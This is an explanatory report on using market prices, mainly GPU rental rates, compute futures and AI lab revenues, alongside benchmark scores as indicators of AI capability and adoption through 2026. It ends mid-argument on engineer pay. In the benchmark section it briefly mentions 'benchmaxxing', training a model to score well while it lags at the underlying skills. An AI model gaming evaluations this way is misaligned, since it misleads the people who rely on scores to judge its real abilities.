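# Market prices as indicators of AI progress and adoption

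## What prices and benchmarks each measure

Market prices are one source of evidence on how fast AI is advancing and spreading. Analysts watch the hourly rent on a GPU, the kind of processor developers use to train and run most AI models. They also watch the price of a token, the unit of text (about three quarters of an English word) in which sellers measure use of a model, and the prices of shares and bonds whose value depends on how AI develops. Prices appeal to analysts partly because the more familiar evidence, models' scores on standard tests, leaves a good deal out.

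"Progress" here means both capability, which is what an AI system can do when someone tests it or puts it to work, and diffusion, or adoption, which is how widely and intensively people and firms use AI. A model can get much better while few firms change anything, and use can spread without a better model, for instance because an existing one becomes cheaper. So a price that tracks diffusion well may track capability poorly, or the reverse.

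### Benchmarks and their trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so evaluators can compare different models on the same test. Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores become hard to tell apart. To follow progress for longer, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses results from the many models tested on several of these benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model scores higher on the index by doing well on the harder benchmarks.

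A straight line fitted to past benchmark scores can provide a simple forecast. Epoch AI fitted one to the scores and release dates of the 13 models that set a new record on release between September 2024, when OpenAI launched the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and stood at about 162 on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the data. Extending it by five months adds about 6 points, which gives a projection of about 168 for early November. To get a margin of error, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and allowed for the usual scatter of models around it. The resulting 90% range ran from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which is at the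 top of that range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the index's method, reports a linear rise over time. The method does not force this result, since the calculation uses no information about dates or computing power. The rise has since become faster, however. Before reasoning models, the frontier score rose by 6 points a year. At that rate it would have reached only about 144 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. A benchmark-based forecast assumes that whatever drove recent progress will continue at the same rate.

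An index point has no natural meaning, which is one reason many forecasters prefer a measure from the AI evaluator METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) estimates that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the longest horizon would grow from two hours to 16 hours in 21 months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

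### What a score leaves out

Benchmark scores omit the cost of achieving them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, but the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Part of the rise in record scores therefore came from extra computation. A gain that needs ten times the computation is a smaller advance for the people paying for it than the score suggests.

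An average score can hide differences in reliability. Suppose one AI agent always succeeds on half the tasks in a test and always fails on the other half, while a second has an even chance of succeeding on every task. Both score 50%. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one produced. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging the results. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. The paper applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. METR is more hopeful. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50%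 horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so, but it publishes no figure for 99% because that would take many more tasks.

Some benchmarks come fairly close to measuring whether anyone would pay for an AI's work. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. Clients originally paid about $600 per project on average (Brand and Burnham 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*), but nobody pays for the AI's version. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to go together with real usefulness. However, they would not take even a very high score as a sign that AI could do the whole job, because the tasks come fully specified, with no back-and-forth and no surrounding business.

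In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. Even when a model can do a task, it may cost more than the task is worth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI hopes future research will show whether an extra point on the index translates into revenue. The same essay mentions "benchmaxxing", which means training a model for high scores while it lags at the underlying skills.

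### Why a price might do better

*Intelligence Futures*, a blog essay, proposes markets in future computing power, partly as a running forecast of AI progress. Its main argument is that traders, unlike pundits, lose money when they are wrong.

A second argument is that prices reflect information that people hold privately. The head of a research group may know that a new model will soon need thousands more GPUs, a data-centre operator that a shipment is late, and a bank that its staff have stopped using the assistant it bought. None of them publishes this, but each acts on it by renting more or less than before, which moves the rental rate. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general case in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, using tin as his example. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether somebody has found a new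 use for tin or a source of supply has disappeared.

Hayek thought it significant that users of tin do not need to know why its price has risen. But an analyst who wants to learn about AI from the price of computing power is mainly interested in what caused that price to change.

### The same price rise from different causes

Take an invented rental market for the H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Let *p* be the rental rate in dollars per hour. Buyers want 200 − 50*p* thousand GPUs, so they want fewer as the rate goes up, and owners offer 60 + 20*p* thousand. (Straight-line demand is a simplification, but *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) calls it a common choice in the pricing of cloud capacity.) At $2.00 an hour both sides arrive at 100,000 GPUs and the market clears. Now suppose that the rate rises by 40%, to $2.80. Here are three ways it could have happened:

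| What changed | Buyers want (thousands) | Owners offer (thousands) | Rental rate | GPUs rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 − 50*p* | 60 + 20*p* | $2.00 | 100,000 |
| More demand | 256 − 50*p* | 60 + 20*p* | $2.80 | 116,000 |
| Less supply | 200 − 50*p* | 4 + 20*p* | $2.80 | 60,000 |
| More demand and less supply | 240 − 50*p* | 44 + 20*p* | $2.80 | 100,000 |

Someone who sees only the rental rate cannot tell these apart. If *a* is the first number in the buyers' column and *c* is the first number in the owners' column, the market clears where *a* − 50*p* = *c* + 20*p*, so *p* = (*a* − *c*)/70. The rate depends only on the gap between *a* and *c*, so any gap of 196 gives $2.80. The number of GPUs rented is (20*a* + 50*c*)/70, a different combination of *a* and *c*, so someone who knows both the rate and the quantity can solve for *a* and *c*.

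Economists call this the identification problem. It is harder to solve in real markets than in the example, because nobody knows the slopes (the 50 and the 20) precisely. Quantities still help. If the rate and the number of GPUs rented both rise, demand must have grown, whatever happened to supply. If the rate rises and the number rented falls, supply must have shrunk, and demand could have risen or fallen.

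Falling prices are just as ambiguous. Suppose buyers want 200,000 more GPUs than before at every rental rate, and owners bring 256,000 more to market. The rate then drops by 40%, to $1.20, while the number of GPUs rented more than triples. An analyst who looked only at the rate might report that the AI boom was over. This scenario is plausible because supply grows quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. That figure only roughly indicates growth in rental supply, because it includes chips that their owners use themselves and never rent out.

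A confirmed rise in demand also doesn't show what the GPUs are used for. A laboratory may be renting them to train a more capable model, or a software company may need them to serve more customers with an old one. The first use would be evidence about future capability and the second about adoption, but the rental rate is the same for both.

### Prices for today and prices for the future

GPU rents and token prices balance current demand against current supply. For many commodities, expectations about the future also affect today's price through storage. If traders expect oil to be expensive next year, they buy and store it this year, which raises the current price. Computing power can't be stored, because an hour that a GPU spends idle can't be used later. 杨 notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a news report on planned GPU futures, that the usual relation between spot and futures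 prices therefore doesn't apply to computing power. For the same reason, the rent for a single hour reflects little about expected future prices. A rent fixed for a year reflects more, because both parties have to guess how the hourly rate will change over the year.

Shares and bonds are different in kind. A buyer pays today for money that will arrive later, so the price has to rest on some view of the future. In the textbook formula, the value of a share is

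$$V = \sum_{t} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $E[D_t]$ is the payment that investors expect in year $t$ and $r$ is the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing risk. Every term in the sum lies in the future, and in that sense a share price is a forecast by construction. The payments on an ordinary government bond are fixed in advance, so its price moves with the interest rate instead, and beliefs about AI can enter only through that rate. A GPU rent may still turn out to foretell something, but one has to show this from the record, because nothing in the way the market sets the rent guarantees it.

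Prices are forecasts, but they can be inaccurate, and they have their own identification problem because different causes can move a price by the same amount. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $5 a share every year forever. If they require a return of 10%, the share is worth $50. Its price rises by 11% if they come to expect $5.56 a year, or if the return they require falls to 9%. Expected payments can also change for reasons other than AI progress. *Intelligence Futures* argues that Nvidia's shares are a poor proxy for AI progress because they mix the demand for computing with Nvidia's power over its competitors. A strong rival chip could make Nvidia's shares fall sharply while making computing more plentiful.

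A futures contract on GPU rents would be closer to a direct forecast of the price of computing. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list such contracts for Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 GPUs. However, The Information reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have regulatory approval in time for an early-October launch.

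### Four tests for a price

Whether a particular price is any use as an indicator of AI progress comes down to four questions.

1. Did it turn first? A leading indicator turns before the thing that analysts want to foretell, a coincident one turns with it, and a lagging one turns afterwards. Prices have a built-in advantage that is easy to mistake for foresight, since they appear daily and surveys of AI use appear months late. The fair comparison is with the date when adoption changed, and not with the date when someone published the figures.
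2. Did it move the right way? This needs a prediction made in advance, and the prediction is often less obvious than it looks. Better models could raise GPU rents, by making each hour of computing more valuable, or lower them, by getting the same work done in fewer hours.
3. Could something else have moved it? For a rent, the first suspect is supply, and the remedy is to look for quantities. For a share, the suspects include the required return and the company's competitors.
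4. Does it bear on capability or on diffusion? A rise in token sales, say, is direct evidence that people are using AI more, and only weak evidence that the models have improved.

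## H100 rental rates from 2023 to 2026

H100 rental rates had a long fall between a shortage in 2023 and a second shortage in 2026. The hardware stayed the same throughout, so improvements in the chip can't explain changes in the rate.

### Three years of prices

In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis tracks the rate for one-year H100 contracts. Each month it surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) and publishes the range covering the middle half of the rates. The table also gives the firm's composite index, which combines the survey with prices collected from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). All figures are in dollars per GPU per hour.

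| Period | One-year contract, middle half | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
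| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

The midpoint for one-year H100 rentals fell by 44%, from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes the low prices of that period to spare capacity. Several neoclouds could usually bid for the same customer, and each wanted to keep its machines busy before the next generation of chips undercut them.

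The recovery was much faster. The midpoint rose only a few cents by January 2026, then climbed to $2.35 in March, 38% above its low. In five months, it had returned to its spring 2024 level and regained about half of what it had lost since 2023.

The rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose later and further than the H100's. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200's spot rental price, on a daily index from the company Ornn, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By then the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, was $1.80 cheaper, at $3.15.

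Two sets of figures are available for November 2026. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculated the median price that cloud providers posted for on-demand use at the start of the month. The other set consists of "implied" prices for 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not explain how its source calculates them. (The B300 is a more powerful relative of the B200.)

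| GPU | Posted on-demand median (Sarı) | Implied price (EconoTimes) | Change in the implied price over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $4.61 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

The implied price is below the posted price for the H100 and above it for the other three chips. An H200 costs 18% more than an H100 in the posted series and 133% more in the implied series. The two series disagree partly because owners rent out the same chip on very different terms, so a GPU has no single rental rate.

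### How the rental market works

A customer who rents on demand pays a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot capacity is cheaper, typically by 46% for chips of the H100's generation according to Sarı, but the provider can interrupt it. SemiAnalysis defines the short-term market as on-demand rentals, spot rentals and contracts of less than three months. The capacity in this market is often left over from longer contracts. The typical customers for contracts of three months to about three years are smaller AI companies. AI laboratories dominate contracts of four or five years, and a single contract can cover 24,000 to 48,000 or more of Nvidia's recent GB300 GPUs.

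Neoclouds like long contracts because they can borrow against the promised income, and their lenders can be less concerned about GPU rental rates in year three. These contracts also make the market harder to read, because much of the world's rented capacity has a price agreed years ago. Changes in market conditions affect only the price of capacity that comes up for rent now.

On-demand prices tend to stay flat for months and then jump, because a provider changes its price only when its utilisation, the share of its GPUs that customers are renting, gets very low or very high. Suppose a provider with 1,000 GPUs charges $3.00 an hour and rents out 600 of them in January, 800 in February and 980 in March, and then raises its price to $3.60. The price is flat for three months and then rises 20%, although demand grew the whole time. This is why SemiAnalysis regards utilisation as the best high-frequency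 indicator of demand in the on-demand market.

However, utilisation can't exceed 100%, so once all 1,000 GPUs are rented, it can't show how many customers the provider is turning away. The on-demand market for H100s reached that point in February 2026, when SemiAnalysis began to list it as sold out. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs kept them even after providers raised prices.

A one-year rate can keep rising at that stage because the two sides negotiate it for each new contract. SemiAnalysis calls the one-year segment the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market. Customers for one-year contracts are mainly companies other than the AI laboratories, along with large buyers that have run short of their own capacity. The leading laboratories get most of their computing power through longer contracts, so the one-year rate is a better guide to how widely companies use AI than to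 the training of frontier models. However, a laboratory that needs a few thousand extra GPUs for a training run can also push the rate up.

### Why the indices disagree

The hourly rental price of an H100 in mid-October 2026 was $2.74 by one measure and $3.53 by another, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure came from completed rentals at neoclouds, with more weight on the larger ones. The higher figure was the median of 36 on-demand prices advertised by 34 providers.

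The difference in method could produce such a gap without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one provider rents out 900 H100s at $2.50 an hour, a second rents out 50 at $3.50, and a third rents out 50 at $4.50. The median advertised price is $3.50, but the average weighted by the number of GPUs is $2.65. The example leaves out discounts, which would widen the gap. SemiAnalysis warns that there is no guarantee anyone pays the posted price.

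Advertised prices for the same GPU also cover a processor, memory, networking and level of service that differ from one offer to the next. Sarı found on-demand H200s priced from $2.09 an hour at the provider Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

In the table of H100 prices above, the one-year midpoint rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while SemiAnalysis's composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives the biggest cloud companies more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. The firm also designed the composite to be steady. Its software rejects implausible jumps, temporarily reuses a provider's last price if a new one is missing, and blends in each new survey result gradually. These are sensible precautions against bad data, but an analyst who followed only the composite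 would have seen no sign of a shortage in which, according to SemiAnalysis, half the providers it asked had sold out.

Comparing price levels across indices can give implausible results. Ornn's index put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March, and SemiAnalysis put the one-year H100 rate at $2.35 that same month. Together, these figures would mean that the newer, faster chip was slightly cheaper. Meanwhile, some customers were trying to get B200 spot capacity from Amazon at $14 an hour.

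A long-running series can also mislead if the chips in it change. In Sarı's data, the on-demand median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes the B200, which Tunguz says reached the market in September 2025, so at least some of the increase must come from more expensive chips joining the group. Changes within a series are more reliable when it tracks one chip and one contract length, which is the main advantage of SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rate.

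### Futures on GPU rents

In May 2026, CME Group announced plans for futures on H100 and B200 rental rates. It set out the terms in August in *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month, and settles in cash against an index from the data company Silicon Data. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months.

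Suppose a software company expects to rent 100 H100s next June and buys 100 June contracts at $3.00 an hour. If the index settles at $3.50, the company receives $0.50 × 730 hours × 100 = $36,500. This covers its extra cost if its own rent has also risen by 50 cents an hour, but only half of it if its rent has risen by a dollar. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) notes this risk, and the disagreements between indices suggest it is large.

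The contracts missed their October launch because the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) extended its review, initially to 9 November, saying the contracts raised "novel or complex issues". CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already questioned the length of the review in August. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports his complaint that the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product.

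In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC raises concerns about the underlying market, which it describes as fragmented. Buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private, and a few dominant companies may have a lot of pricing power. US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A cash-settled contract is only as trustworthy as its index, and a big GPU owner with a large futures position might be able to profit by changing the rents it charges.

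The CFTC suggests that compute futures could provide information about general trends in AI adoption. That information would be hard to extract from the price of the H100 contract. A contract that settles in late 2029 is tied to a chip design that will be seven years old by then. Its price would depend on traders' expectations about both demand for computing and the quality of newer chips. It might fall because of weak demand for AI or an excellent new product from Nvidia.

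### Demand and supply in the 2026 rise

SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand largely to AI agents, and coding agents are its main example. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 added to the demand, since any company can run them on rented GPUs. Image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Seedance, whose users often generate many versions before they are satisfied, also added to it.

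Supply tightened at the same time. Memory chip prices rose sharply in January, and SemiAnalysis estimated that two common types were on track to reach about four and five times their price of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them. Some GPU owners delayed or abandoned new clusters that no longer looked profitable enough. AI laboratories also renewed their contracts for older H100s and H200s, which kept those machines from returning to the market.

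Demand must have grown, because SemiAnalysis reports that customers took up most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, while the rate was rising. A shortage of servers probably contributed too, since the missing servers would have absorbed some of the new demand. It is hard to tell from the timing how much each contributed, because almost nine-tenths of the rise in the one-year rate between October and March came after January, when memory prices and demand were both climbing steeply.

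Some of the demand came from fear of the shortage. Customers kept on-demand GPUs they would otherwise have given back, and neoclouds rushed to buy hardware before it became more expensive. SemiAnalysis calls the process self-reinforcing. An analyst measuring AI use should discount this demand, because a company that keeps a GPU just in case pushes up rents without running more AI. The effect could reverse quickly if customers came to believe the shortage was ending.

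SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the GPU rental market because it sells pricing data and helps laboratories find GPUs to rent. Much of its evidence about demand is anecdotes from that work. Its price survey is more reliable because the firm checks it against actual transactions.

H100 rents seem to have risen at the same time as AI use rather than before it. Anthropic's revenue nearly tripled in the same few months in which the one-year rate began to rise sharply. A subtler sign of growth came a little earlier, when rents held steady in late 2025. Most people in the industry had expected them to drop as machines from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, became available. Someone who looked only at the price chart, without knowing about that expectation, would have had no reason to notice the sign.

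Tunguz argues that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. The spring of 2026 does not fit this well. The one-year H100 contract rate was already 22% above its low by February, while the surge in B200 spot prices began in March. These are two different chips, so the comparison does not disprove the claim, but a 90-day lead should have been easy to see in a move this large.

### Rents and model releases

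Tunguz also marked the dates of model releases on a chart of B200 spot prices and concluded that every major release since September 2025 "preceded or coincided with" a jump. He argues that this is because new models need new chips. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, can take in very long texts, and he thinks only Blackwell GPUs have enough memory for that. If he is right, rents respond directly to new capabilities, which would make this claim more important for AI forecasting than the previous one.

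Major model releases are so frequent that a price jump on a randomly chosen date would have a good chance of closely following one. The 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's trend line, from September 2024 to June 2026, came out seven or eight weeks apart on average, and there were many other major releases that did not set a record. To show a connection between releases and prices, one would have to compare price changes just after releases with changes at other times. Tunguz does not do this, though he says that the correlation is imperfect and that supply shocks also matter.

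Such a comparison would have to account for a lot of noise in weekly rents. In the week to 28 November 2026, soon after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the implied rent of an H200 rose by 14.7%, while that of a B300 fell by 5.7%. By Tunguz's reasoning, the B300, a Blackwell chip, is the one that should have benefited, so the release may not explain the H200's rise.

Timing is also a problem for the GPT-5.5 example, because B200 rents began rising in early March, about seven weeks before the release. OpenAI might have been renting extra GPUs in preparation, which would make rents a valuable leading indicator. But the large laboratories get most of their capacity through four- or five-year deals, so much of a launch's effect would never reach the spot market. The server shortage is a simpler explanation for the rise.

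The longer H100 record gives little support to the idea that better models push rents up. When reasoning models sped up progress on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, the one-year H100 rate was about $2.30. It kept falling for another year, to $1.70, because owners were adding GPUs faster than customers wanted them. The H100 rate would therefore have been a misleading indicator of AI capability throughout that year. Tunguz's claim concerns a newer chip and a spot price, so it could still be true in some form.

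### How long an old chip keeps earning

Rental rates are also relevant to a dispute over how companies account for the GPUs they own. A company that buys a GPU spreads the cost in its accounts over the chip's expected life, a practice called depreciation. Many financial analysts criticised companies that assumed a six-year life. The analysts expected each new generation of chips to do the same work so much more cheaply that the old chips would soon earn very little.

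The lifespan an owner assumes for a GPU has a large effect on reported profit. If an H100 and its share of the server cost $36,000 (an invented figure), the owner would record an expense of $6,000 a year over six years or $12,000 a year over three. An H100 rented around the clock at $1.70 an hour brings in about $14,900 a year. Before electricity and other running costs, the owner would report a yearly profit of $8,900 with the six-year lifespan and $2,900 with the three-year lifespan.

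Until October 2025, rental rates mostly supported the critics' view. They had fallen 44% in about two and a half years, or 21% a year, and the cheaper Blackwell machines were only beginning to arrive. Rents then started to rise. SemiAnalysis reports that by March 2026 customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some contracts ran until 2028. At $2.35 an hour, the GPU in the example brings in about $20,600 a year.

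By a rough calculation, the rise in rents in early 2026 could extend the H100's useful life past six years. Owners have a reason to keep a GPU running for as long as its rent exceeds its running cost. The calculation assumes a running cost of $1.00 an hour and an H100 that went into service in April 2023. If the rent had kept falling by 21% a year from its October 2025 level, it would have reached $1.00 when the chip was a little under five years old. If it falls at the same pace from its March 2026 level, it will reach $1.00 when the chip is about six and a half.

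Tunguz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same spring. The B200's premium over the H200 had shrunk to $0.28 in November 2025 and widened to $1.80 by April. He takes this as a sign that older chips were losing value, but they lost it only relative to the B200. Depreciation depends on what the old chip earns, and the H200's rent was rising. The B200 rented for $2.31 in early March, so an H200 cost at most $2.03 if the gap was never smaller than $0.28. By late April it cost $3.15, an increase of more than half.

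The critics may still be right. The first H100s were only about three years old in the spring of 2026, so nobody had seen whether one would still make money in its fifth or sixth year. A shortage had kept their rents up, and enough new capacity could make rents fall again. Stock-market investors seem to have expected such a fall. SemiAnalysis was surprised to find the shares of the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN near the bottom of their recent range while rents were rising sharply.

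Prices for older chips offer the nearest thing to a direct test of the expectation that old chips quickly become worthless. Nvidia introduced the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, and in November 2026 its median posted price was still $1.94 an hour, about half that of the H100, according to Sarı. The V100, from the generation before that, was listed at $0.99. The A100's price is hard to reconcile with that expectation, even though many of the A100s on offer were made after 2020 and a posted price does not prove that anyone pays it.

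## The argument that human-level AI would multiply compute rents

One-year H100 rents stayed between about $1.45 and $3.40 an hour from 2023 to the spring of 2026, through two shortages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x*, argues that better AI could push them far above that range. His argument, first published as a blog post in July 2026, needs four premises:

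1. An AI as capable as a human software engineer could run on one H100, or on newer chips with the same computing power.
2. Engineers would still earn about what they earn now, which he puts at over $250,000 a year.
3. Companies would bid for the GPU until its rent came close to the value of that work.
4. Chipmakers could not increase supply fast enough to stop the rise.

A year has 8,760 hours, so $250,000 a year is $28.54 an hour. That is about ten times the $2.74 that renters paid at neoclouds in mid-October 2026. Patel gives a multiple of 15, which implies a spot rate of about $1.90. CloudZero (2026) gives a median of $3.25 for September, which would make the multiple just under nine.

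Patel's estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out the extra hours an AI could work, though he mentions them. An engineer works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, while an AI could also work nights and weekends. At a human pace, it would do the work of more than four engineers, worth about $1.1 million.

### Revenue, compute and margins

Patel also approaches the question through the accounts of AI laboratories. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the laboratories' computing power has only tripled. If both trends continued, Anthropic would have revenue of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Patel does not predict this, but asks what would have to be true if it happened. A laboratory's revenue is

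$$R = \frac{s \, K \, c}{1-m}$$

where *K* is the computing power it uses, *s* is the share that goes to inference (running models for customers), *c* is the price of a unit of computing, and *m* is the margin, the part of revenue left after paying for inference. If *R* grows tenfold and *K* threefold, the rest of the formula has to supply the missing factor of 3.3.

A higher inference share can't multiply compute rents enough on its own. Patel thinks the share is now around half, so it could at most double, and only if the laboratory stopped training new models. In a follow-up interview, Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (no relation) puts the share at 40% and expects it to fall. The other two terms would then have to grow by a factor of more than 3.3.

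If the price of computing stayed the same, margins would have to reach about 94% for the same computing to earn 3.3 times as much revenue. Patel believes that Anthropic's margin on its Fable model is probably above 80%, so inference costs about 20 cents per dollar of revenue. Earning 3.3 times as much would cut that to 6 cents. He doubts that such a margin would survive competition. If the margin rose only to 90%, revenue from the same computing would double, and the price of computing would have to rise 67% for revenue to reach 3.3 times its current level.

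The result depends heavily on the starting margin. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's company-wide margin at about 44% in the second quarter, and the same growth would raise that to only 83%. However, 44% looks too low. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 2.08 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure, including research. That spending was therefore 48% of revenue, so a 44% margin would require large additional costs.

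Sacra's third-quarter figures fit Patel's view that some of the money goes to the owners of computing power. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure spending fell to 1.72, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

But the formula is an accounting identity, so it can't show that revenue will grow tenfold. If revenue grew fivefold, the missing factor would be 1.7, and a rise in the margin from 80% to 88% would account for it with no change in the price of computing.

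### What Google pays SpaceX

Patel's main example of expensive computing is a deal from June 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus other processors and memory, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) reports. With 730 hours in a month, that is $11.46 per GPU-hour. (Patel rounds the payment to $900 million, which gives $11.21.)

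He describes the GPUs as a mix of GB200s and GB300s and the price as roughly twice the spot rate. That is about right for the spring, since the B200 spot rate Tunguz reported in late April was $4.95. By November, Google's rate was 43% above the posted on-demand median for a B200 in Sarı's data and 23% above the B300 median. Part of that narrowing comes from comparing Google's rate with on-demand prices instead of spot prices.

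These chips do more work per hour than an H100, so the deal's price is much further below $28.54 than it looks. In Sarı's data, a B300 rents for 2.4 times as much as an H100. On that basis, Google's price is equivalent to about $5 for an H100.

Even so, customers don't normally pay extra for a contract of almost three years. Dylan Patel thinks SpaceX could charge more because it had already built the data centres. Most cloud companies have to sign a customer before lenders will finance construction, which gives the customer bargaining power. SpaceX could offer capacity almost immediately to companies that were short of it. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" for unexpected demand, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

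Anthropic, SpaceX's other large customer, got a lower price. It agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026), or $5.27 per GPU-hour. The price gap is smaller per unit of electrical power, so the chips probably differ. Dylan Patel puts the two deals at about $25 million and $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $10–15 million for most computing. He expects most computing to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, which is at most double the current price.

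### How many GPUs replace one engineer

Nobody knows how much computing a human-level AI engineer would need, and Patel's result depends heavily on it. If one AI engineer needed ten H100s, each GPU would be worth $2.85 an hour, almost exactly what it rents for now.

Estimates of the brain's computing power don't narrow this down much. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at the precision developers commonly use, so matching a brain would take between ten and a thousand of them. An AI that does an engineer's work might need far less computing power, because it doesn't have to imitate everything a brain does.

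The number of GPUs needed to run an AI engineer is likely to fall quickly. The AI Corner estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold a year. An AI engineer that needed ten H100s would therefore need about one after two years. Each GPU would then be more valuable at a given salary, but the same GPUs could run nine times as many engineers, which would put downward pressure on the salary.

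### Whether engineers would still earn $250,000

Patel defends the salary on the grounds that economists reject the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Skilled immigration, for example, generally does not lower wages in the long run, because newcomers bring new ideas and let everyone specialise more. He concedes that an influx of AI workers might be too large and fast for this to hold.

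One commenter on Patel's blog post objected to the analogy, pointing out that companies can copy an AI worker and redeploy it instantly, while people take years to change specialisms. This is a serious objection, though each copy still needs computing power, which limits the influx of AI workers while GPUs are scarce. Another commenter objected that immigrants are also consumers and AIs are not. That is less convincing, because somebody receives the income from an AI's work and can spend it.

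How far pay would fall depends on how many more engineers employers want as pay falls. Suppose the number of engineers, human and artificial, rises tenfold. If each 1% cut in pay makes employers want 1% more engineers, pay falls to $25,000. If it makes them want 2.5% more, pay falls to about $100,000. The table shows the highest rent an employer would pay for one H100 in each case.

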